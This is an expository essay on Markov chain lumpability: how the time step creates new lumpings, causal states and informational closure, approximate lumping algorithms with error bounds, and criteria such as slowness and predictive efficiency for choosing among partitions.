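Over two steps, states 1 and 3 swap, as do 2 and 4, so an observer who reads the chain every second step sees the blocks {1,2} and {3,4} alternate. An observer who reads it at every step sees each block twice in a row, so the current block alone does not determine the next one. After four steps every state returns to itself, so the four-step transition matrix is the identity and every partition is lumpable.

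With readings every third step, the system appears to go round the cycle backwards, and only three partitions are lumpable. Lengthening the interval therefore doesn't always give more lumpable partitions, though multiplying it by a whole number never gives fewer.

The effect isn't limited to cycles. Consider this chain, again made up for illustration:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
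| 1 | .4 | .2 | .4 |
| 2 | .2 | .4 | .4 |
| 3 | .4 | .4 | .2 |

When the chain is observed at every step, {1,2 | 3} is the only non-trivial lumpable partition. After two steps, the chain is in its original state with probability .36 and in each of the other two with probability .32, whatever the original state was, so all five partitions are lumpable when the chain is observed at every second step.

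If P is diagonalizable, each eigenvector of P is also an eigenvector of P^k, with its eigenvalue raised to the power k. New lumpings can appear only if different eigenvalues of P have the same kth power, because any linear combination of their eigenvectors is then also an eigenvector of P^k. The three-state chain has eigenvalues 1, 0.2 and −0.2, and the last two have the same square. The cycle has eigenvalues 1, −1, i and −i. Their squares are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and their fourth powers are all 1.

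The five-state chain has eigenvalues 1, .5, .4, .15 and 0. These are distinct and nonnegative, so their powers are also distinct, and the same four partitions are lumpable at every interval. The other partitions come closer to passing as the interval grows. After ten steps, the probability of being in any given block varies by only about .001 between starting states. An observer who reads the chain every ten steps would need a very long record to distinguish the readings from independent draws, for which every partition is lumpable.

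A modeller can avoid accidental matches between eigenvalues by working in continuous time, where the condition applies to transition rates and there is no interval to choose. Uniformisation, a standard way to turn such a model into a discrete chain, places the steps at the ticks of a random clock. Michel and Siegle note that a partition ordinarily or exactly lumpable in continuous time remains so at any clock rate. Sampling the process at fixed intervals can still produce extra lumpings if the rate matrix has complex eigenvalues. For example, if a system tends to go round a cycle, some intervals can hide its direction.

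## Macrostates built from an observer's records

Partition refinement needs the transition matrix, but an observer may have only a record of past readings. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore explain how to build a description from such a record. They argue that macrostates depend on both the observer and the system, because the observer chooses what to measure and the dynamics then determine which distinctions help forecast those measurements. Their construction does not always give the coarsest lumpable refinement. For an observer who watches both lamps of the stationary five-state chain, it gives four states, while the refinement has five.

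### Grouping records by what they predict

The construction comes from computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989. Two past records are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future readings, and the classes of equivalent records are the causal states. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes them as minimal sufficient statistics for prediction, which means that they keep all the information in the record that helps to forecast later readings and discard the rest.

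An observer of both lamps sees the partition {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5}. In the stationary chain, the block process for this partition is Markov, so the forecast depends only on the latest reading. Each of the four readings gives a different forecast, so there are four causal states.

An observer who sees only whether the state is 3 has infinitely many causal states. Just after a reading of 3, the probability that the next reading is 3 is .60. After one, two, three and four readings of "not 3" in a row, that probability is .288, .261, .251 and .248. It keeps changing, though by less each time, so each number of steps since the last 3 is a separate causal state. The coarsest lumpable refinement for the same observable has only five blocks, but using it requires knowing the microstate, which this observer can only estimate.

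Shalizi and Moore call a division of the records prescient if it forecasts future readings as well as the full records do. The causal states are prescient by construction. They are also the coarsest prescient division, because a class that mixes records with different forecasts averages those forecasts and so loses information. Any other prescient division therefore refines the causal states, apart from records that have probability zero.

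The causal states also form a Markov chain, even if the readings don't. Two records in the same causal state give the same probabilities for the next reading. If the same reading then follows both, the extended records also give the same probabilities for all later readings. The present causal state and the next reading therefore determine the next causal state.

### Adding and dropping variables

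Once observers have the causal states, they can compare them with the values of their current readings. Sometimes the two coincide, and the current readings then predict future readings as well as the whole record does. This happens with the readings of both lamps, and Shalizi and Moore give the example of the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium.

If the causal states are finer than the readings, the observer needs another variable. For example, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields, an effect known as hysteresis. An observer who records only the present field therefore has to remember past ones. Measuring the magnetization as well removes the need for this memory.

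Several variables may serve equally well. For example, an observer who knows the pressure and volume of an ideal gas gets the same macrostates by measuring either temperature or the number of molecules, and can choose whichever is more convenient. If no instrument can measure a suitable variable, the observer can still work out the causal state from the record.

If the causal states are coarser than the readings, some distinctions between readings don't help with forecasting. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, but the two ends of a rod are interchangeable. If an observer records the direction as an arrow, chance determines which end gets the arrowhead, so treating opposite arrows as the same reading loses no predictive power.

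Partition refinement only splits blocks, so it never takes this last step. For example, D'Angeli and Donno's chain has two pairs of states, {a,b} and {c,d}. Its partition {a,c | b,d} is lumpable, so refinement does not change it. But the readings behave like fair coin tosses, so every past record gives the same forecast and there is only one causal state.

The causal states can also be neither finer nor coarser than the readings. For example, if an instrument shows the position of a moving particle and the result of an unrelated coin toss, the observer should add the particle's velocity and drop the coin toss.

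Shalizi and Moore also consider spin glasses, magnets with conflicting interactions between their spins, as an apparent counterexample. Their response to oscillating fields can vary with frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude, so forecasts may depend on the very distant past. This happens because a spin glass has many local energy minima and can take extremely long to cross the barriers between them. Shalizi and Moore propose using the probabilities of being in each minimum as macrovariables, which removes the need for a history. This requires very many variables, and which minima to include depends on how long the experiment lasts.

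### What is unique about causal states

In their introduction, Shalizi and Moore claim that every set of observables has a unique coarsest refinement with Markovian dynamics. The theorem they rely on, which Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001, instead shows that, for given readings and their probabilities, the causal states are the unique coarsest prescient division of the past records. It doesn't compare different observables or cover partitions of the system's own states.

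For those partitions, the claim is true only if "Markovian" means lumpable. The stationary four-state chain in the previous section is a counterexample, because the observer of state 4 could choose between two such refinements, {1,2 | 3 | 4} and {1 | 2,3 | 4}. The causal states are unique, but there is one for each number of steps since the last 4, so they match neither partition. If the observer requires lumpability instead, the unique answer is {1,2 | 3 | 4}.

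Shalizi and Moore connect records to the system's states by assigning each causal state a region of phase space (the set of all microstates). Each region contains the microstates whose pasts would have produced a given kind of record. This works for deterministic, reversible dynamics, such as those of classical mechanics, because each microstate then has only one past. In the clock that rings only at twelve, for example, the time since the last ring identifies the hour, and both constructions give twelve states.

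However, Shalizi and Moore also allow random dynamics, in which the same microstate can follow many records. In the five-state chain, the system can be in state 5 any number of steps after it was last in state 3, so for the observer of state 3, state 5 is compatible with infinitely many causal states. These causal states describe what the observer can learn about the system from the record, and they don't partition the microstates.

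### Markov records and closed records

For the observer of both lamps, the record is Markov but not informationally closed, because learning the microstate would still improve the forecast.

The improvement can be measured using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Outcomes with probabilities p have an entropy of −Σ p log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit. The table gives the average entropy of the next reading in the stationary five-state chain, given only the present block, the whole record of blocks, or the microstate.

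| Partition | Present block | Whole record | Microstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3 \| 4,5} (red) | .881 | .881 | .881 |
| {1,2,4 \| 3,5} (blue) | .569 | .569 | .569 |
| {1,2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5} | 1.405 | 1.405 | 1.362 |
| {1,2 \| 3,4,5} | .416 | .415 | .351 |

Geiger and Temmel prove that, for a stationary, irreducible and aperiodic chain, the block process is Markov exactly when the first two numbers are equal, and the partition is lumpable exactly when the first and third are equal. For both lamps together, knowing the microstate saves .043 bits per step on average. The whole saving occurs when both lamps are on, which is 11 per cent of the time, and it is then .41 bits per step.

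The saving can be much larger. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example with four states. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, the sequence of blocks {1,2} and {3,4} is as random as fair coin tosses, so a record of past blocks doesn't help predict the next one. But someone who knows the current microstate can predict the next block with certainty.

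A record can also be closed without being Markov. In the four-state cycle from the previous section, the block process for {1,2 | 3,4} is not Markov, but the last two readings determine the next one, so also knowing the microstate would not improve the prediction. Rosas and colleagues count this as informational closure because the observer in their definition knows the whole macroscopic past. Under Atay and colleagues' stricter definition, closure implies the Markov property, but not the reverse. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) also lists closure and the Markov property as separate conditions on a higher-level description.

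This distinction matters when someone intervenes in the system. Suppose an experimenter turns on the red lamp by putting the system in state 1, 2 or 3. The lamp will be on at the next step with probability .7 whichever state the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter turns on both lamps, the probability that they will agree at the next step is .9 from state 1 and .3 from state 2, while the usual forecast is .6. The four-state model gives correct forecasts for an undisturbed stationary system but can be wrong just after an intervention.

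### Two machines and three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use this distinction to define when a macroscopic process is self-contained, by analogy with software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers, whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. They ask when a natural system has a macroscopic level that is similarly independent of microscopic details.

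Let X be the microscopic process and Z a macroscopic variable that is a function of its current state, such as the readings of both lamps. Rosas and colleagues build two machines for predicting Z:

- The ε-machine groups past records of Z that give the same forecasts for the future of Z. Its states are the causal states of Z.
- The υ-machine groups past records of X that give the same forecasts for the future of Z. The letter is upsilon, for "underlying".

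For both lamps in the stationary five-state chain, the ε-machine has four states and the υ-machine has five. The υ-machine has an extra state because the microscopic record distinguishes state 1 from state 2.

The υ-machine does not always match the coarsest lumpable refinement, because it groups states only by their current forecasts. Suppose two states both lead to a waiting stage, followed by a green or a red light with equal probability. From the first state, the colour is chosen at random at the end of the wait, and from the second, at the start. Both states give the same forecast of the lights, so the υ-machine merges them. A lumpable partition that distinguishes the lights has to separate them, because only the second leads to waiting states in which the colour is already fixed.

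Rosas and colleagues then define three kinds of closure:

- Z is informationally closed if the microscopic past adds nothing to what the past of Z reveals about the future of Z. In terms of conditional mutual information, I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.
- Z is causally closed if its ε-machine and υ-machine have equivalent states, so that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other.
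- Z is computationally closed if the causal states of Z are a function of the causal states of X, so that one can obtain the macroscopic machine by merging states of the microscopic one.

The review *Emergence* (2025) explains the first condition as being able to predict the macroscale without microscopic details, and the second as being able to control it without them. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Each machine is the coarsest division of its own records that gives the best possible forecasts. If forecasts from records of Z are as good as those from records of X, the coarsest divisions must agree.

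This makes "causal closure" a property of forecasts and does not by itself establish what an intervention would do. Rosas and colleagues say it supports claims about interventions only if X describes the system completely. If X omits something that influences the system, the causal states are only the best available guess at the causes.

Causal closure also implies computational closure when Z is a function of the current microstate. Records of X that give the same forecasts for X also give the same forecasts for Z, so the states of the υ-machine are a function of the causal states of X. Under causal closure, the same is true of the states of the ε-machine of Z.

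Computational closure does not imply causal closure. The five-state chain X has five causal states because the five rows of its transition matrix are all different. Merging states 1 and 2 gives the four causal states for both lamps, so the readings are computationally closed but not causally closed.

### How closure relates to lumpability

For a stationary, irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain, every lumpable partition gives an informationally closed process. In the other direction, if a partition gives a process that is both informationally closed and Markov, the partition is lumpable. The second result needs the Markov property because of cases such as the observer of {1,2 | 3,4} in the cycle. (The cycle itself is periodic.)

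To cover processes that are not Markov, Rosas and colleagues apply lumpability to the causal states of X, which always form a Markov chain. They prove two correspondences:

- If Z is computationally closed, the causal states of X are weakly lumpable. Conversely, merging them in a weakly lumpable way gives a computationally closed process.
- If Z is informationally closed, the causal states of X are lumpable in the ordinary, strong sense. Conversely, merging them over a lumpable partition gives an informationally closed process. This correspondence requires the chain of causal states to be irreducible and aperiodic.

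Informational closure is therefore more robust than computational closure. Informational closure depends on the transition probabilities between causal states, while computational closure can also depend on whether the system is in its stationary distribution.

### The lattice of self-contained levels

Rosas and colleagues conclude that the self-contained levels of a system form a lattice, which they call the blueprint of its functional architecture. They also describe the causally closed functions of the state as a sublattice of all functions of the state. This would require the join and the common refinement of any two causally closed functions to be causally closed too.

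The five-state chain contradicts this second claim. Its causally closed partitions are the four lumpable ones, because any two of its states have a common predecessor. A record can therefore leave both states possible, so memory cannot make up for a difference between their forecasts. The red and blue partitions are causally closed, but their common refinement, {1,2 | 3 | 4 | 5}, is not. The causally closed partitions of this chain form a lattice, but not a sublattice of the lattice of all partitions.

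Rosas and colleagues state the theorem for computationally closed partitions, but the join of two such partitions may not be computationally closed. In the four-state chain with two competing refinements, {1,2 | 3 | 4} and {1 | 2,3 | 4} are computationally closed. Their join, {1,2,3 | 4}, has infinitely many causal states, so its causal state can't be a function of the chain's four states.

The blueprint avoids both problems because it consists of the lumpable partitions of the causal states of X. These partitions form a lattice for the same reason that the lumpable partitions of any Markov chain do. Using causal states in place of the original states also removes some uninformative levels. For example, if part of a system is pure noise, its value is informationally closed, but it has only one causal state, so in the blueprint it is the same level as a constant observable.

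D'Angeli and Donno's chain has seven lumpable partitions. Four of them, including the singleton partition, have two causal states, which record whether the system is in {a,b} or {c,d}. The other three, including {a,c | b,d}, have one causal state. The blueprint therefore contains only two levels, the current pair and the trivial one. Unlike lumpability alone, it identifies the pair as the only informative macrovariable without using an observable.

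This is because the causal states of a Markov chain group together states with identical rows. Splitting a state into two versions that behave alike, which was a problem for exact lumpability, does not change this grouping. The two versions have identical rows, so they belong to the same causal state.

Rosas and colleagues give a larger example, the Hopfield network, though they use it to illustrate closure. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which neurons switch on and off and stored patterns determine the connections between them. The probabilities of each neuron's next state depend only on how closely the current activity matches each stored pattern. With 100 neurons and one stored pattern, 2^100 states reduce to 101 degrees of match.

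In a typical chain, however, all the rows differ, so the causal states are the original states. The five-state chain is an example, and its blueprint is the same diamond as before. The ten independent spins also keep all their lumpings, provided that each spin's present state affects its next one, so their blueprint still has at least 678,570 levels.

### Who determines the macrostate

Shalizi and Moore name the physicist E. T. Jaynes as a leading defender of the view that entropy is purely subjective, a measure of what someone doesn't know about a system's molecules. On the corresponding view, macrostates reflect the variables we are able and willing to observe. Shalizi and Moore object that the subjective view of entropy has the absurd implication that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it.

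This is a good objection to the idea that ignorance makes ice melt, but the view about macrostates doesn't require that idea. One can hold that observers choose the variables and that physics determines how those variables change. Watching the red lamp makes "on" and "off" the macrostates, but the lamp stays on with probability .7 whether or not anyone watches it. In this weaker form, the view attributed to Jaynes is close to Shalizi and Moore's own.

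Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions". The observer decides what to predict, and the dynamics then fix the causal states. This explains how several levels of description can be correct for one system. Thermodynamics describes a fluid by totals and averages over the whole system, while hydrodynamics describes it by local densities. An observer needs the hydrodynamic description to predict local densities, but not to predict the totals. Neither description is more objective than the other. However, Shalizi and Moore suggest that good macrovariables also predict their own future more efficiently than microstates do, and they leave open why so many of these macrovariables are totals, such as energy.

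Their claim that each question has a definite answer holds only if the question specifies more than which lamps to forecast. To forecast both lamps, an observer who relies on past readings of a stationary chain needs four states, but needs five if the forecast must be as good as one from the microstate. The question must also specify the time step. Shalizi and Moore note that if someone measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, the readings have no predictive value, and a single causal state is enough.

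Rosas and colleagues describe the system by the whole lattice, so they don't need to start from one observable. Once the microscopic process is given, the lattice is as objective as the transition probabilities, but this doesn't make any one of its members the system's objective macrostate. In the five-state chain, the red and blue partitions are both lumpable, so saying that the system's macrostate is "red lamp on" requires choosing between them.

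In some systems, the transition matrix doesn't determine which lumpable partition to use. For example, exchanging two independent spins with the same flip probabilities leaves the matrix unchanged but turns the partition by the first spin's state into the partition by the second's. Any rule that uses only the matrix and ignores the names of the states must therefore select both of these partitions or neither. It can select the partition by the number of up spins, because the exchange leaves that partition unchanged.

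The lattice also depends on how the modeller describes the microscopic process. For example, reading the four-state cycle every second step gave seven lumpable partitions instead of three. Even a lattice that doesn't depend on which macroscopic observable someone prefers can therefore depend on the earlier choice of time step and microstates.

No symmetry of the five-state chain exchanges the red and blue partitions, so they are not interchangeable as two identical spins are. A rule based on the matrix could therefore select one of them, but it would need a criterion other than membership in the lattice, because both belong to it.

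## Approximate lumpability and the choice of tolerance

If state 1 of the five-state chain led to itself with probability .29 instead of .30, and to state 5 with probability .31, neither the red nor the blue partition would be lumpable. Exact lumpings are rare, especially in chains estimated from data, but modellers still want smaller chains. Geiger mentions models of language, chemical reactions and interacting agents that are too large to simulate or have too many parameters to estimate from the available data. Modellers therefore look for partitions that are nearly lumpable.

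One way to define approximate lumpability is to choose a tolerance ε and call a partition ε-lumpable if, for any two states i and i′ in the same block and every block B, p(i, B) and p(i′, B) differ by at most ε. With ε = 0, this is the Kemeny–Snell condition. More partitions qualify as ε increases. In the five-state chain, four of the 52 partitions qualify at ε = 0, five at .05, eight at .10, nine at .15 and fourteen at .20.

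### Why the coarsest refinement is no longer unique

For example, a chain might move from states a, b and c to an absorbing state t with probabilities .50, .55 and .60, and otherwise stay where it is. An observer sees only whether the chain has reached t, so the starting partition is {a,b,c | t}. With a tolerance of ε = .05, this partition fails because the probabilities for a and c differ by .10. Both {a,b | c | t} and {a | b,c | t} pass. Neither refines the other, and their join is the starting partition, which fails. The observer can therefore merge b with either a or c, and the tolerance doesn't determine which.

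The proof that joins of lumpable partitions are lumpable followed a path of states with equal probabilities, which works because equality is transitive. Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, since a can be close to b and b close to c without a being close to c. Small differences along the path can add up to a large one, so the proof does not carry over to approximate lumpability.

If two states differ by ε in their probability of moving into each of two blocks, they may differ by 2ε in their probability of moving into the union. Partition refinement starts with large blocks, so it may separate two states that could have stayed together in a finer partition.

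Both effects can occur in the five-state chain. Suppose an observer sees only whether the state is 1. The table gives the coarsest ε-lumpable partitions that keep state 1 apart from the others.

| Tolerance | Coarsest partitions that pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | the singleton partition |
| .05 | {1 \| 2,4 \| 3,5} |
| .10 | {1 \| 2,3 \| 4,5}, {1 \| 2,4 \| 3,5} and {1 \| 2 \| 3,4 \| 5} |
| .15 | {1 \| 2,3,4,5} |

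At a tolerance of 0.10 there are three candidate partitions, none of which refines another. One refines the red partition and another refines the blue one, so the observer again has to choose between the lamps, even though the starting observable was neither lamp.

The tolerance also depends on the time step. If the observer reads this chain only every ten steps, all 52 partitions pass at ε = .01.

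### How fast errors can grow

A tolerance limits the error in one step, but a modeller usually wants to know the error after many. Michel and Siegle give a bound for this. Let p₀ be the starting distribution over the states, b₀ the starting distribution over the blocks and P̃ the lumped matrix. Let U be a matrix with one row per block that divides the block's probability among its states, by equal weights or any others. The reduced model then estimates the distribution over the original states after k steps as b₀P̃ᵏU, while the true distribution is p₀Pᵏ. The bound is

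‖b₀P̃ᵏU − p₀Pᵏ‖₁ ≤ ‖b₀U − p₀‖₁ + k · ‖P̃U − UP‖∞.

The left side is the sum of the absolute errors in the state probabilities, so it cannot exceed 2. On the right, ‖b₀U − p₀‖₁ is the initial error, which arises if the weights in U do not match the starting distribution within each block. The matrix P̃U − UP is the difference between two ways of taking a step from a block: moving in the reduced chain and then dividing the probability among the states, or dividing it first and then moving in the full chain. Its norm is the largest total discrepancy for any block.

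The bound grows linearly because each step multiplies the existing error by P, which cannot increase its total size, and adds a new error no larger than ‖P̃U − UP‖∞. Michel and Siegle also give a sharper version that weights each block's discrepancy by the probability of being in that block. They show that neither version can be improved in general, because some starting distribution attains the bound at the first step whenever the discrepancy is positive.

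This bound concerns the probabilities of the original states, so it can be large even when the forecasts for the blocks are perfect. For the red partition with equal weights, ‖P̃U − UP‖∞ is .40, and the bound exceeds its maximum useful value of 2 after five steps. Yet the two-state model of the red lamp is exact at every step. The error is large because the states within a block are not equally likely. With stationary weights the discrepancy falls to about .10. Michel and Siegle give a three-state example in which no choice of weights makes the discrepancy zero for an ordinarily lumpable partition.

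If only the block probabilities matter, the same reasoning gives a bound with VP̃ − PV in place of P̃U − UP, where V again records which state belongs to which block. For example, if a modeller merges a and b and uses the average probability, .525, of moving to t, the error in the block probabilities grows by at most .05 per step. Starting from a, the bound after three steps is .15, but the actual error is about .036 because most of the probability has reached t in both models by then.

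### Searching for nearly exact lumpings

Michel and Siegle developed an algorithm for an approximate version of exact lumpability. They call a partition ε-almost exactly lumpable if, for any two states in a block, the differences between their incoming probabilities from each block add up to at most ε. They note that there is generally no unique coarsest partition of this kind.

The algorithm adapts their splitting procedure for exact lumpability. In each round, it divides every block into clusters of states whose incoming probabilities from the current blocks differ by at most ε in total. In the a, b, c example, a similar procedure for outgoing probabilities would have to group b with either a or c. Michel and Siegle usually leave such decisions to a standard clustering program. For large chains, they sometimes use a faster method that puts each state in turn into the first cluster whose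 reference state is close enough, so the order of the states can affect the result.

The algorithm was tested on discrete-time versions of several continuous-time models. The table gives the sizes of some of the reductions and their discrepancies ‖P̃U − UP‖∞, which bound the error added per step.

| Model | States | Blocks | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression in bacteria | 43,957 | 30,476 | .0060 |
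| Predators and prey | 10,201 | 9,972 | .0057 |
| Two clusters of workstations | 15,540 | 5,523 | 0 |
| | | 2,537 | .0022 |
| Mobile network | 842 | 234 | 0 |
| | | 123 | .0019 |

The workstation and network models shrink a great deal. The network model's 234 blocks come from the symmetry among its three identical mobile devices. The predator–prey model hardly shrinks until the discrepancy reaches .0092, and at that level a single block is just as accurate. Its stationary distribution is close to uniform, so a single block with equal weights is nearly stationary. The single-block reduction is useful only if the system also starts close to the uniform distribution.

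A small ε guarantees a small discrepancy, but the bound can be very loose. For a continuous-time version of the network model with ε = .1, the bound was 947, while the actual discrepancy was about .057. In practice, a modeller has to run the algorithm and measure the error because a suitable ε can't be worked out beforehand.

### Fixing the number of blocks instead

Another approach is to fix the number of blocks and look for the partition with the smallest error. Geiger, Petrov and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck*, measure the error by a Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which is roughly the number of bits per step needed to correct the forecasts of the best Markov model of the blocks. They assume the chain is stationary, irreducible and aperiodic, which rules out the example with the absorbing state t.

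The divergence rate is hard to calculate because the block process usually has a long memory. Geiger and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound, which is the uncertainty about the next block given the present block, minus the uncertainty about the next block given the present microstate. For an observer of both lamps, the bound is the saving of .043 bits calculated earlier, although the divergence rate is zero. The bound is zero only for lumpable partitions, so minimising it favours partitions that are close to lumpable.

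Even this bound requires searching all partitions with the chosen number of blocks. To allow a faster search, Geiger and colleagues replace it with a looser bound that measures how much information the blocks lose about the next microstate. A standard method, the agglomerative information bottleneck, then merges two blocks at a time, each time choosing the pair whose merger loses the least information.

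This shortcut can miss an exact lumping. In one three-state example, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 with probability .05, so {1,2 | 3} is lumpable. But 1 and 2 mostly lead to each other, so merging them hides which of the two comes next. This leaves 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the next microstate, compared with .55 and .69 for the other two-block partitions, and the method chooses {1 | 2,3}.

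The same thing happened in a 202-state model of a gene that switches on and off and produces a protein while it is on. The gene's switching doesn't depend on the amount of protein, so the two-block partition into "on" and "off" is lumpable. The search found this partition only after Geiger and colleagues specified in advance that all the "on" states should form a block. Here the modeller's choice of observable led to a better result than the automatic search.

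### What the analyst has to supply

Choosing a partition still requires an observable or some other restriction, even with a tolerance or a fixed number of blocks. The one-block and singleton partitions have no lumpability error, so a search that minimises only this error can always return one of them. Fixing the number of blocks excludes them but may still leave a tie. For example, the red and blue partitions both have two blocks and zero lumpability error.

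The analyst also has to choose an error measure, and different measures rank the partitions differently. The next table compares four partitions of the five-state chain by the largest difference in outgoing probabilities within a block, by Michel and Siegle's discrepancy with equal weights, and by Geiger and colleagues' bound in bits.

| Partition | Outgoing difference | Discrepancy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
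| one block | 0 | .40 | 0 |
| {1,2,3 \| 4,5} (red) | 0 | .40 | 0 |
| {1,2,4 \| 3,5} (blue) | 0 | .07 | 0 |
| {1,2 \| 3 \| 4 \| 5} | .30 | 0 | .043 |

The last partition is the worst by two measures and perfect by the third. It is the best choice for recovering the probabilities of the original states, but the others are better for forecasting the blocks reliably from any start. The discrepancy also differs between red and blue, but only because equal weights happen to fit the blue blocks better.

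Deng, Mehta and Meyn proposed another cost function in 2011, which is lowest for reduced chains whose present state reveals the most about the next one. It is lower for blue than for red, since the present reading of the blue lamp carries .153 bits of information about the next reading, compared with .119 for red. Lumpability doesn't require this kind of predictability. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* extends both kinds of cost to models that remember several past readings, and shows how much the choice can matter. It applies two cost functions to a model of successive characters in *The Great Gatsby*, each time sorting the characters into four groups. One gives groups that largely correspond to lower-case vowels, lower-case consonants, spaces with closing punctuation, and capitals with numbers. The other gives groups with no obvious meaning, including one that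 contains only the space, the apostrophe, Z and x.

### Whether a gap in the error settles the choice

A defender of approximate lumpability could reply that these choices matter less when there is a clear gap between small and large errors. Suppose that c moved to t with probability .90 instead of .60. Then a and b would be within .05 of each other, and c would be at least .35 from both. For any tolerance from .05 up to but not including .35, {a,b | c | t} is the unique coarsest refinement of {a,b,c | t} that passes. Closeness is transitive over this range, and two analysts who chose quite different tolerances within it would get the same partition.

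Some real models behave this way. In the continuous-time network model, Michel and Siegle's algorithm found the same 123 blocks with ε = .1 and with ε = 1.6. At ε = 3.2 it found 110 blocks, and the discrepancy rose by a factor of about 30, from about .057 to 1.7, which is a good reason to stop at 123. Geiger and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the number of blocks at a local minimum of their bound, where adding or removing a block makes the error larger.

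This rule is reasonable when there is a gap, but there may not be one. In the gene expression model, the error rises gradually as the number of blocks falls below about 30,000, so the choice of stopping point depends on how much error the analyst will accept.

Whether a gap appears also depends on the method. Michel and Siegle generated 100 random chains with 200 states and a nearly exact 20-block structure. When they grouped states using the singular value decomposition of the transition matrix, the error dropped sharply at around 20 blocks. With a simpler version of that method, the error declined only gradually. The algorithm for almost exact lumpability did not find the 20 blocks, and needed about 120 to reach a similar error. A gap is therefore evidence of structure in the chain, but the absence of one may only mean that the method detects a different kind of structure.

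Even a clear gap may not single out one partition. In the five-state chain, the smallest outgoing difference is 0 with two blocks, .05 with three and .10 with four, so this measure is lowest for two blocks. Among the two-block partitions, there is another gap between the lowest difference, 0, and the next lowest, .15, but the red and blue partitions both have a difference of 0.

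## Criteria that could single out one lumpable partition

A modeller can choose between the red and blue partitions by scoring each on how slowly its macrostate changes, how well its current macrostate predicts later ones, how much effect an intervention on the macrostate has, or how many observers would arrive at the partition. Blue scores higher than red on most of these criteria, but the full five-state chain scores higher than both on several, and some of the rankings change with the time step or the list of states.

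### Why totals, and why temperature

An ideal criterion would also explain some facts about macrovariables that Shalizi and Moore list as open puzzles. The first is that so many good macrovariables are extensive, meaning that the value for the whole system is the sum of the values for its parts, as with energy or the number of molecules. Shalizi and Moore only sketch an answer. If the parts are nearly independent, their fluctuations largely cancel in the total, so totals behave regularly in large systems and are good candidates for measurement. Many other extensive variables may be equally regular at any one time but not Markov over time, and physicists may ignore them. On this account, being extensive explains why a variable is easy to observe but not why it is Markov.

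Another puzzle is that some macrovariables are reusable. Temperature is useful for almost every system, and it plays a similar role in systems whose microscopic physics has little in common. A shortage of instruments can't be the whole explanation, because other measurable variables aren't so widely useful. For example, the average direction of the molecules is a good variable for a nematic liquid crystal, but measuring it in an antiferromagnet makes no sense. Shalizi and Moore say that, as far as they know, nobody has explained why some macrovariables are reusable.

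Each criterion below scores the partitions of a single chain. Such a score could help with the first puzzle by favouring totals, but it can't explain why the same variable works in so many other systems.

### Slowness

Physicists often look for variables that change slowly. Fast variables soon settle into a pattern that depends on the slow ones, so a long-range forecast can leave out the fast ones. For a lumped chain, the second-largest eigenvalue measures slowness, because the correlation between a lamp's readings t steps apart is the t-th power of this eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is .4 for red and .5 for blue, so blue is slower. Blue also changes less often, on 16 per cent of steps versus 30 per cent for red.

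To select a partition, this criterion needs one extra rule that excludes the one-block partition, because a constant never changes, and another that breaks ties. Lumping only removes eigenvalues, so no non-trivial lumping can be slower than the full chain, which here also has a second eigenvalue of .5. The criterion therefore selects Blue only if ties go to the partition with fewer blocks.

Even with these rules, the result is informative only because the right eigenvector for .5 has two different values, one for each blue block. If the slowest eigenvector had a different value in every state, as the one for .15 does, only the singleton partition would keep it.

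Slowness does not favour collective variables either. With identical independent spins, a single spin and the total number of up spins have the same second eigenvalue. If one spin flips a tenth as often as the others, the slowness criterion selects that spin.

Slowness does have the advantage that the interval between readings doesn't affect the ranking of the two lamps. An observer who reads the chain every k steps finds eigenvalues of .5^k and .4^k, so blue is still slower. But the criterion assumes that long-range forecasts matter. Someone who wants to know the red lamp's next reading gains nothing from learning that the blue lamp is slower.

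A defender can reply that real systems often have such a large gap between slow and fast variables that nearly every observer cares about the slow ones. Suppose the eigenvalues were .99 and .4. After ten steps the slow variable would have a correlation of .90 with its present value, and the fast one .0001, so anyone forecasting that far ahead could ignore the fast variable. This is a strong argument for systems with such a gap, but the lamps don't have one. After ten steps their correlations are .001 and .0001, so neither is worth forecasting.

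### Predictive information and predictive efficiency

Predictive information is the amount, in bits, by which past readings reduce uncertainty about future ones. For a stationary Markov chain, it equals the entropy of the state minus the entropy of the next state given the present one. For the full chain this is 1.827 − 1.468 = .359 bits, compared with the .119 bits for red and .153 for blue given earlier.

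No partition can score higher than the full chain on this criterion. Merging states can only discard information, so the present block can't contain more information about the next block than the present state contains about the next state. Geiger points out that any measure of informativeness with this property is highest when nothing is merged, so the modeller has to add a restriction, such as a limit on the number of blocks. With a limit of two, blue scores higher than red, but the modeller chose that limit.

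Predictive efficiency is predictive information divided by the entropy of the macrostate, or the share of the information in the present macrostate that bears on the future. Shalizi and Moore, who take the ratio from A. Jay Palmer, say that a coarse variable emerges from a finer one if it is a function of the finer one and has a higher predictive efficiency. The efficiencies are .119 for red, .211 for blue and .197 for the full chain, so by this definition the blue lamp emerges from the five-state chain and the red lamp doesn't. James Crutchfield uses the term "submergence" for cases like red, where the coarse variable is less efficient.

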